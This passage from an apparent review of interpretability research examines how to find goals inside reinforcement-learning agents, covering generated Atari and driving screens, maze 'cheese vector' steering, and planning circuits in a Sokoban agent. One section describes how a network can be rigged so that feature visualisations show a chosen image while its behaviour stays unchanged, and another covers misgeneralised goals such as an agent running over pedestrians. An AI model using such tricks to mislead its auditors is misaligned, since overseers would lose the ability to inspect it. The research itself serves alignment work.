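The pixel error counts more where the agent's output is sensitive to the pixels. Without this weighting, the decoder could leave out the ball in Pong, which is tiny but essential. Q(s) is the list of the agent's outputs, so the second term penalises rebuilt frames that the agent would respond to differently. This resembles feature inversion applied to the agent's last layer. KL measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard bell curve. Keeping it small should make random numbers drawn from that curve decode into plausible screens.

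As a check, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play while receiving only the rebuilt frames. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Game | Real frames | Frames from an ordinary autoencoder | Frames from the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

In Pong and Atlantis, the generator kept what the agent needed. In Q*bert, the agent lost half its score, so that generator's pictures probably omit something important to the agent.

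To search for low-value screens, the researchers lowered a smooth version of the highest Q-value:

M(q) = Σ qᵢ e^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

With β = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 5, M is about 4.93, close to the better action's value. A low M means even the best action looks bad. They generated high-value screens by raising a smooth version of the lowest Q-value, which finds situations where every action looks good. Their third target was a wide gap between the values of the best and worst actions, which finds moments when the choice of action matters.

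### What the generated screens revealed

Many high-value screens showed the agent about to gain something, such as scoring a point in Pong or overtaking a car in the racing game Enduro. In Kung Fu Master, high-value screens offered many points, while low-value ones contained no enemies. A simpler reading than a taste for danger is that enemies are the source of points. The Atari agents also discounted future reward by 5% per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. Their highest-rated screens would therefore tend to show imminent rewards, whatever the agents did later.

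The best-known result concerns Seaquest, where the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for screens where the network gave that action a high value. Many of the screens they found for every action showed very little oxygen, although going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is that low. They inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. When they watched it play, suffocation was the main cause of death.

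The prediction was right, but I think the pictures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. An agent that often suffocates spends a lot of time low on oxygen, so its 10,000 frames would contain many such screens, and the generator would draw them often whatever the search target. Low oxygen also appeared in the search for low-value screens. A comparison with random samples from the generator would have shown how much of the pattern came from the search. The researchers noted that the flaw could be found in the original frames, though looking through a handful of generated ones was much easier.

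They also built a driving simulator and trained actor-critic agents in it. When they searched for situations in which one agent would brake, most of the pictures contained cars or people, but some showed an empty road. This revealed that the agent braked unnecessarily.

Another agent learned to drive among pedestrians who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens for which it predicted little future reward. The 16 they displayed featured traffic lights, other cars and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people was bad. When they moved it to a version of the simulator in which distracted pedestrians walked into the road, it ran them over.

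The generator alone could also have produced this result. It was presumably trained on drives among careful pedestrians, so it had few or no examples of a person in front of a moving car. It might have failed to generate such an image even for an agent that rated collisions as terrible. The missing image was a good reason to run the second test, which provided the evidence.

Rupprecht and colleagues showed that the generator was not simply copying its training frames. 73% of the generated driving scenes differed substantially from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But a scene can pass that test with a new arrangement of cars and buildings and no new kind of event, and a dangerous agent may behave dangerously only when a new kind of event occurs.

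### How realistic should the search be?

*Feature Visualization* (2017) places these methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the search to realistic images. With no constraint, the search finds noisy patterns that activate the network strongly but never occur in practice. With a very strong constraint, the search amounts to looking through real examples, which brings back the problem of the lawn mower and the grass. Learned generators are near the strong end. They give the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the generator.

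The researcher's taste can also affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, a separate article with the same title, points out that researchers in this field adjust their procedures until the pictures satisfy them, rather than committing to one beforehand. For an agent, this could mean adjusting the generator until the high-value screens look like what the designers hoped the agent wanted.

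When a search is only weakly constrained, a network can also be built to mislead it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a classifier with a unit that responded to feathers in natural photographs, but activation maximisation on the same unit produced a doughnut. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural image and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. When they changed the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone could presumably use the same method to build a critic that scores game screens normally but makes a search for its highest-rated screen return an image the builder chose.

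Geirhos and colleagues then examined unmanipulated networks and found that optimised images activated largely different paths through them than natural images did. An image can therefore maximise a network's rating and still reveal little about how the network rates the situations it encounters.

Researchers have found the same difficulty in planning agents, which use a world model, a network that predicts the results of a sequence of actions, to search for the sequence with the best predicted outcome. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studied a planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples again around those, for 30 rounds. A longer search could produce a plan that had a low predicted cost but failed in the simulator. None of the scores tested reliably separated the failing plans from the successful ones.

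*CriticJEPA* (2026) found that a world model could usefully rank plans suggested by a separate method that took the goal into account. The model's rankings of plans produced by gradient search, the procedure used in activation maximisation, were uninformative. This suggests generating candidates without the network's own score and using the score only to compare them.

Even realistic generated scenes can mislead if they combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) tested value estimates on new combinations of objects, including traffic at a roundabout. The network gave them much the same values as familiar combinations, as if it had memorised its estimates. The values a network assigns to novel generated scenes may therefore mean very little.

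Other recent work has the more modest aim of generating counterfactual states, which are versions of a real situation changed so that the agent would act differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) starts from a user's question about why the agent didn't take some other action, and generates an earlier state in which it would have. In a user study, these states made people significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. The method examines the policy directly, and staying close to a real situation limits how far the search can stray. But it explains one decision at a time, so it doesn't give an overall picture of what an agent values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that generate counterfactual states, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive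 Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual methods to agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Looking for value without labels

All these searches need a value output to maximise. A policy network has none, although it might compute something similar internally when choosing an action. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such a quantity in agents that play Pong against each other and have separate critic and policy networks.

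They adapted an unsupervised method, which needs no examples labelled with the right answer. It relies on the fact that one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so a position worth v to one player must be worth −v to the opponent. The team recorded each moment of play from both players' viewpoints and passed both versions through the same network. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at one layer, penalising it whenever its scores for the two versions did not add up to zero. A second penalty stopped it from scoring everything as zero.

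In late layers of the critic, with some versions of the second penalty, the probe found something like value. In earlier layers and in the policy network, it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features also fit the symmetry, since a ball on one player's side is always on the far side from the opponent. Value must satisfy the training condition, but many simpler facts about the game satisfy it too, and these were more prominent in the activations.

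The team also trained probes using the critic's outputs as labels, and these did find a representation of value in the policy network. As with the maze probe in *Represented but Not Used*, this doesn't show that the policy uses it. The critic's outputs were also poor labels, because it rated most positions as even until the ball had already passed the agent. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues describe the work as an initial exploration and did not measure how closely their probes matched either the critic or the actual rewards. A reader suggested moving the paddle so that it missed the ball by increasing amounts, to see whether the score behaved like expected reward. That would have separated value from the ball's position, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

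*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a linear probe to predict which of four actions a language model will choose, by scoring the state that each action leads to. The labels are the model's own choices, so the probe is less likely to track an irrelevant fact about the scene. But because the probe was fitted to choices, predicting similar choices can't show that the model computes anything like value before choosing.

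Removing part of the network gives more direct evidence. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Pong agent with only three active neurons in a layer shared by the actor and the critic. One neuron carried almost no information about which action the agent would take, but its activity correlated with the value estimate at 0.52. Removing that neuron cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4. The paper calls it a value encoder. That label seems too simple to me, since another of the three neurons correlated with value almost as strongly, at 0.51. The critic doesn't choose the moves, so the drop in score means the policy must also use the removed neuron, probably in combination with the other two.

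## The maze-solving agent: finding and moving a goal inside the network

The searches on Atari and driving agents started from a network's outputs and worked back to the screen. Another approach is to look inside a policy network for a representation of the agent's destination, change the location it represents, and see whether the agent goes there instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained.

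The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, starting at the bottom left. During training, the cheese was at a random spot in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward and ended the episode. The network receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze and has no memory. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Occasionally it did neither and settled in a dead end. Running right was enough to earn the full reward during training in CoinRun, but the maze agent had to learn something about cheese as well as the corner, because the cheese could be in any free square of the block during training.

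### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues studied mazes with a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 such mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

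The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%. The team's earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes one maze where the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner and another where it did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther away.

The team also concluded that the straight-line distance to the cheese matters even after controlling for the number of steps. That would be odd for an agent that simply maximises reward, since only the steps delay the reward. But the evidence is weak, because the two distances are closely correlated and leaving out either one lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

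### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. The team moved the cheese, looked at the grids, and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it.

To test what these channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze and let the rest of the network run as usual. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should not change the agent's move when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place.

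A second measurement was less favourable. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure should have been close to zero. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The team suggested that they had picked channels with an unusually large effect on behaviour, and that the average understates large changes at a few important squares.

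Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 where the cheese is. In the most striking edit, the researchers set just one of its activations to 5.5, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that activation.

They scored each edit by how readily the mouse took the direct route to the chosen target:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the route and each p is the probability that the mouse takes the correct step. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the score averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when the team instead set one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means only a 1.3% chance of going straight to the target without a pause or wrong turn, though the mouse may still get there after a mistake.

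Targets far from the route to the corner were the hardest to reach. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese outside these 11 channels.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team's other main edit used a *cheese vector*. They ran the network twice with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese present and once without, and took the difference between the two sets of activations at the same layer. They then subtracted that difference at every later step:

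A′(now) = A(now) − [A(start, cheese) − A(start, no cheese)]

At the starting square the terms cancel, leaving exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. They don't cancel at other squares, where the edit could easily have disrupted the network, but the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made the mouse's movements incoherent.

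Subtracting the vector seems mostly to hide the cheese at one location, much as erasing it from the picture would, rather than remove the agent's desire for it. If the vector represented desire, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but in the team's further tests this had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. And the edited mouse often behaved just as it did when the cheese was absent. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and erasing the cheese had different effects, so the subtraction must do more than hide the cheese.

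Turner, who supervised the project, repeated the subtraction on the other maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese placed within a block of a different size. It worked on essentially all the agents that would detour for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained with a 2 by 2 block. The agent trained with cheese always in the corner square ignored cheese even without the subtraction.

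### A marker is not yet a motive

These experiments are stronger evidence than a picture of what activates a unit. The researchers chose the channels by eye, much as Hilton and colleagues named their coin feature from game images, but they then changed the activations and measured the policy's response. Measuring the policy matters because an actor and its critic can learn different goals. The researchers also tested the agent in mazes where the cheese and the corner were far apart.

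Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show how hard it is to interpret attribution maps on their own. They made pixel attribution maps for a maze agent from the same family. In one maze, the map strongly highlighted the area near the cheese, but the mouse moved the opposite way, towards the top right corner. To test whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese, they placed the mouse there with the cheese to its left. It had about a 51% chance of moving down and less than a 10% chance of moving left.

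A successful edit doesn't show why the mouse wants cheese, or whether "wants" is the right word. A reader of the forum post asked why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One reply defined the motivation as whatever part of the computation draws the agent toward a location that depends on where the cheese is. By that definition, the channel is part of the motivation because changing it changes where the agent goes.

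The definition is workable, but it doesn't distinguish seeking something from avoiding it, which matters for predicting behaviour. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would also need to track the cheese's location, and might use a channel just like channel 55. Moving the marker would change this mouse's route too, but would drive it away from the marked place. The two mice would differ in how the later layers use the marker, which the team wrote that they did not yet understand for any of the 11 channels.

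Researchers have come closer to editing what counts as the goal in agents that receive their goal as an input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that heads for places it represents similarly to the goal, even when a shorter path leads to the real goal. When the researchers made the agent's representation of one patch match that of the goal, the agent often detoured through the patch, even on runs where it later reached the goal. This edit changed which places resembled the goal, while the edit to channel 55 changed only where the cheese appeared to be. But the researchers had the advantage of knowing which representation stood for the goal.

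### The separate pull towards the corner

The mouse still headed for the top right when the cheese was hidden, so something else was drawing it there. Turner looked for a vector for this pull by comparing the network's activations in a normal maze with those in a maze altered so that its paths reached farther into the top-right corner. Adding the difference to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped in a dead end.

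Unlike the cheese vector, the corner vector often worked in mazes with a different layout. It was less reliable when taken from a small maze, and in one case it drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which suggests that the two pulls are at least partly separate. But subtracting the corner vector did not weaken the pull toward the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

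*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looks for the source of the conflict in the last convolutional layer, where many channels seem to mean "go up" or "go right". When channel 121 is strongly active, the mouse usually goes up. The study used 1,000 mazes with the cheese in its training area and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. In all of them, the mouse was at a decision square and channel 121 was strongly active.

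| | Cheese in its training area | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse's most likely move is up | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| The route to the cheese leads up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| The route to the corner leads up | 0.5% | 60.9% |

The channel affected the mouse about equally in both sets, but the sets differed in whether going up led to the cheese. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because decision squares were closer to the cheese in the first set.

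In mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. Going up is seldom useful in these mazes, so weakening any "up" signal would probably have helped. The result confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but not that it represents the top-right corner as a goal.

The study suggests that many such channels each contribute to moving in a particular direction and that the last layers add up these contributions. It also offers a self-described wild guess about how the channels arose. The mouse may have learned to go to the corner first and to look for cheese only later, and training may have stopped before the first habit disappeared. Brown and Young's maze agents also tended to keep what they had learned to value first, although Brown and Young deliberately switched goals during training.

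### Several goals in turn

The cheese agent had only one kind of object to find. In the game Heist, an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, and then reach a gem. A later study trained a smaller network on this game and looked for channels dedicated to each object, like the cheese channels.

The researcher replayed the same sequence of moves in the same maze four times, changing only the object at the end of a corridor. The same channels responded to each object, but at different strengths. Their average activations rose and fell together over the four runs, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the last two convolutional layers. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features with few active at once, also failed to separate the objects.

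If activation strength distinguishes the targets, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might switch the agent from one target to another. The researcher tried this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm.

| Layer | Number added to every activation | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
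| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.3 | Red key, 75% |

The agent could still navigate, and this crude edit worked much better than vectors made like the cheese vector. But nobody could have predicted the results in the table from the theory. Adding a positive number in one layer led the agent to the green key, while adding one in another layer led it to the red key. The gem was hard to select, with a best rate of 50% from an edit to the first layer.

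The study proposes that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. As the agent collects each object, the activations around it rise towards zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number would therefore make the game look further advanced, as if the agent had already collected the blue key. This accounts for the switch to green, but the researcher was unsure why subtracting a number led to red.

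A more direct test supports the idea of marked places. The researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time. When the researcher swapped the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. Zero is a normal value for these activations, while most of the study's edits to single channels needed values far outside the usual range, so this test is better evidence than those edits. However, it covers only one small network, and mostly one saved version of it.

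### Probes that failed in Craftax

A researcher had less success redirecting an agent in Craftax, a survival game. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind chat models, with about 5 million weights. The researcher hoped to find a representation of the agent's current goal, such as gathering a particular resource, and swap in another.

Linear probes predicted the candidate goals accurately from the agent's activations, but probes given only the raw observation were just as accurate. The surroundings and the inventory often make it obvious what to do next, so a probe can predict the next goal even if the network doesn't represent it. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

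The researcher then trained copies of the agent further on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, was enough for the original to match the retrained copies on the new reward.

Transplanting the weights does change what the agent pursues, but each new goal required retraining a copy first. The result shows that a small change to the weights can redirect the agent, but it doesn't show that the original goal was stored in those weights. The researcher interpreted the transplanted weights as strengthening particular reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, and found no sign of a general ability to plan towards any inserted goal.

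### Detecting objectives directly

The maze and Heist studies took detailed work on individual networks. *High-level interpretability*, a 2023 research proposal, aims to avoid most of that work by working out what any objective must look like inside a network and then scanning for it. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. Two of these, that the agent acts optimally and that it generalises perfectly, are false for the cheese agent.

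The proposal defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. It derives two properties from this definition: an objective should contain information about the target, such as the cheese's current location, and the part of the network that selects actions should use that information.

The proposal tests the first property on three versions of the maze network. One, trained with cheese in a 15 by 15 block, usually found it anywhere. Another, trained with cheese only in the corner square, ignored it elsewhere. The third had random weights. The researchers fitted linear probes to each layer to predict the cheese's position, typically using 1,500 mazes. In the middle and later layers, the probes did better on the cheese-seeking agent than on the other two. When the mazes also contained a red gem,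 the cheese-seeking agent's later layers carried about as much information about the gem as the random network's did. The researchers correctly concluded that this agent was pursuing the cheese and not the gem.

The probe scores were originally described as measuring how much information each layer holds about the cheese. A reader pointed out that this can't be right, because no layer can hold more information about the cheese than the image it was computed from. The scores measure how easily a linear probe can extract that information. They are still useful, since training might make a network keep what it needs in an accessible form, but the Craftax result shows that they need a baseline, which here is the random network.

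The method has serious limits, most of them acknowledged in the proposal. Someone must supply a list of possible targets. The probes can't distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that avoids it. They also couldn't detect the goal of reaching the corner, because all three networks encoded the corner's location.

That last failure would matter for the agent that Mini and colleagues studied. Eleven of its channels track the cheese, so the method would probably report that the agent seeks cheese. It would miss the pull towards the corner, where the agent often goes when the two routes split. In the proposal, the method was tried only on the easiest cases, agents that nearly always went to one place or the other.

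Heist poses a different problem, because detecting the agent's target doesn't show how the network steers the agent. A probe on that network could identify the current target with 99.3% accuracy, but zeroing an arm of the maze kept the agent out of that arm whatever it contained. A report that the network's objective was "the blue key" would have missed that it steers by marking places.

The proposal had no method for finding where a network selects its actions, so it did not test the second property. The swaps and edits to the cheese channels partly test it, because they show that the policy uses the information. A more reliable detector would need probes, an intervention test of this kind, and some observation of behaviour to tell seeking from avoiding.

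According to the proposal, objectives should be easier to find in agents that explicitly evaluate possible actions, because such agents need a criterion for evaluating them. The cheese agent may not evaluate actions explicitly. Its "go up" and "go right" channels look more like competing reflexes, so there may be no single criterion for a detector to find.

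## The Sokoban agent: looking for an objective inside a network that plans

An agent that works out a sequence of moves before acting is a more promising place to look for an objective. Researchers at FAR.AI and the University of Cambridge have studied one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They now understand in detail how it plans, but have found it harder to establish what objective it is pursuing.

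### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so pushing a box into a corner can make a level impossible. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 by 8 playing area. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 points for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 points for every step.

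For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 such levels for about 2 billion steps, using a design that DeepMind researchers had published in 2019. The network has about 1.28 million weights. Its core is three recurrent layers, which carry their activations from one step to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one activation per square of the board. The three layers run three times before every move, and then the actor and the critic take the last layer's output as input.

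The network is "model-free", which means nobody gave it a simulator of the game or trained it to predict what its moves would do. If it looks ahead, it learned to because looking ahead earned reward. After training, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

### Pacing and thinking time

The DeepMind team had found that such an agent solves more levels if it sees the opening position several times before it has to move. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same, with a net gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps". Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers, explained in his AXRP interview that the agent also fails some levels it would have solved without the extra time. In the levels it solved only with the six steps, the agent without them put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

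The agent also uses extra moves to get more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step, and most of these loops start within the first five steps of a level. When the researchers gave it six thinking steps before its first move, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also trained versions of the agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these agents did it, while the total number of steps they spent looping or standing still stayed about the same.

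The agent evidently uses the time to compute something, but it could be refining one plan rather than comparing several. Only comparing plans would require a way to score them.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own agent with the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

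For each square of the board, they used a linear probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe was given only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe given the raw board. The Craftax probes had not done better than their raw-input baseline. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate as the agent got more thinking time.

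Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plan in 200 levels they had built with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and a vector for the direction the agent would need to move at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited. In 200 similar levels with two routes for a box, the edits worked 56% to 81% of the time. Vectors from untrained probes worked at most 34% of the time.

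A later study of the 2024 network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that the probes were unnecessary. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye. In 20 of them, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box off that square in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The paper calls these 59 the *path channels*.

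To check that the path channels store the plan, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from the previous step. The agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. They also edited activations to make the agent take a different move than the one it was about to take.

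| What the researchers edited | How often the agent took the intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next move | 99–100% |
| Box-path channels | 86% |
| Activations along the box-direction probe | 83% |
| Agent-path channels | 53% |
| Activations along the agent-direction probe | 21% |

The agent-path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The probes do worse than the channels because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

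### How the network builds and drops a plan

The plan sits in known channels, so Taufeeque and colleagues could work out how it forms by reading the weights that connect those channels. Planning starts at both ends of a path. Some weights respond to the picture of the board and activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.

Other weights then extend these fragments one square at a time. If "push right" is active on one square, they activate it on the next square to the right. Another set does the same in reverse, building a path back from a target. The weights that connect different directions are weaker, so a path usually runs straight and turns only when blocked.

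Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path and can also spread back along it and erase it. In one level, a path growing backward from a target took a wrong turn and ran into a wall. The negative activation spread back towards the junction and weakened the path there, and a different branch replaced it. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

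If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains active. Removing the connections between two of these channels left both routes active.

The researchers found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. They also used what they had learned to improve the agent. On boards much larger than the training levels, paths faded before they reached the other end. Making the weights that maintain the paths 20% stronger let the network solve long zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares. Previously, it had failed on any larger than 15 by 15.

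The account is still incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning, and the researchers can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Sometimes moving the agent by a single square changes its plan for no apparent reason.

### Looking for the score of a plan

The project originally had a different aim, which was to find where a network evaluates its plans. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post about the project, describes this as crucial to inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system's own goal is the one its designers intended. The hypothesis behind the project, set out in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (Garriga-Alonso, 2023), was that the network would hold several candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it served the agent's objectives, and that a probe could read these evaluations.

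He explained on AXRP that this idea is attractive because researchers would not need to understand how an agent represents or judges possible futures. If they found the evaluations, they could tell when the agent expected a large reward, or perhaps remove its long-term goals by setting the evaluations to zero.

Sokoban is a good test of this because we know the reward exactly and can calculate an accurate score. Suppose the last box can reach its target in 7 pushes or in 13, and the agent makes no other moves. With the step penalty and the 3% per-step discount used in training, the short route is worth about 8.5 points and the long one about 6.5. A probe that reads accurate scores should show a clear gap. Researchers can therefore compare a readout with the known reward, although CoinRun showed that knowing the reward doesn't guarantee knowing the agent's goal.

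The first search, in the 2024 study, failed. Linear probes on a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the critic's output. Probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes gave different values to different plans. A probe on each channel's average over the board did almost as well as one on the whole layer. The researchers suspected that the probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that almost fully determines the remaining reward. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not score several plans and pick the best.

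Bush and colleagues saw signs of evaluation only in individual examples. In these, the agent planned an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and formed a longer one. This shows that the network checks whether a plan is possible, which isn't the same as checking how good its result would be.

The *Path Channels* paper proposes that the scores are in the plan itself. Positive activation spreads from the targets and negative activation from the obstacles, and the network selects the route with the stronger activation. This activation resembles the Q-values that the Atari agents acted on. The team's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues), more cautiously call it "sort of a value function".

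### When the longer route wins

If these activations are scores, they leave out part of the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They started the network with both routes partly represented in its activations, each two squares short of the target. The network extended both routes to the target, but the longer one had a stronger activation when it got there, and the network chose it. When the longer route instead started three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

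So the network favours whichever route connects first, even if it is longer. In ordinary play the shorter route usually connects first, because paths grow only a few squares at a time. Connecting early is a proxy for being short, much as reaching the end of a level was a proxy for getting the coin.

This is a serious problem for the original hypothesis. The agent usually takes short routes, but no activation represents a penalty for long ones. Its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search. Someone who read the path activations as the agent's values would conclude that it has no such preference, and would be wrong about most of its behaviour. The critic's output probably reflects length, if it depends on the number of squares in the plan. Reading the critic would give the right answer in ordinary levels but not in the specially built one. This test used a single level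 and an internal state that the network might never reach by itself, so it shows how the mechanism can diverge from the reward but doesn't measure how often that happens.

The *Path Channels* paper presents the agent as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. I find the evidence for planning convincing, but the evidence for a learned value function much weaker. A path activation represents which way a box will go and determines how strongly that route competes with others. No one has yet found anything in the network that represents how good the outcome would be. The 2024 study also describes a level where the agent keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, which an agent that scored plans for the whole level would probably not do.

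The best clue to what the agent plans for is where its paths begin and end. The backward paths start at the targets, so the mechanism is built to get boxes to whatever the network treats as a target. This finding about the agent's objective came from tracing the planner rather than looking for a score. But it leaves the objective ambiguous, as the coin feature in CoinRun does. Targets in training always had the same colour and always earned points, so the mechanism could be aimed at squares of that colour, whether or not they earn points.

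### Maps and plans in a language model

Language models can also play grid games, but they get their goal from the prompt, whereas the Sokoban agent got its goal from training. Finding the goal's location in a language model's activations may therefore show only that the model has processed the prompt. It is more useful to ask whether the model acts on what it represents.

Arghal and colleagues, whose model picked up useless keys, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before each move. The model's moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its mistakes don't come from a simple habit such as always heading right.

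They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on the same grids. The reconstruction placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but missed many walls.

The blur may explain some of the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. I would want a baseline before accepting that figure, because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a random wrong move would often be right on a slightly shifted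 map.

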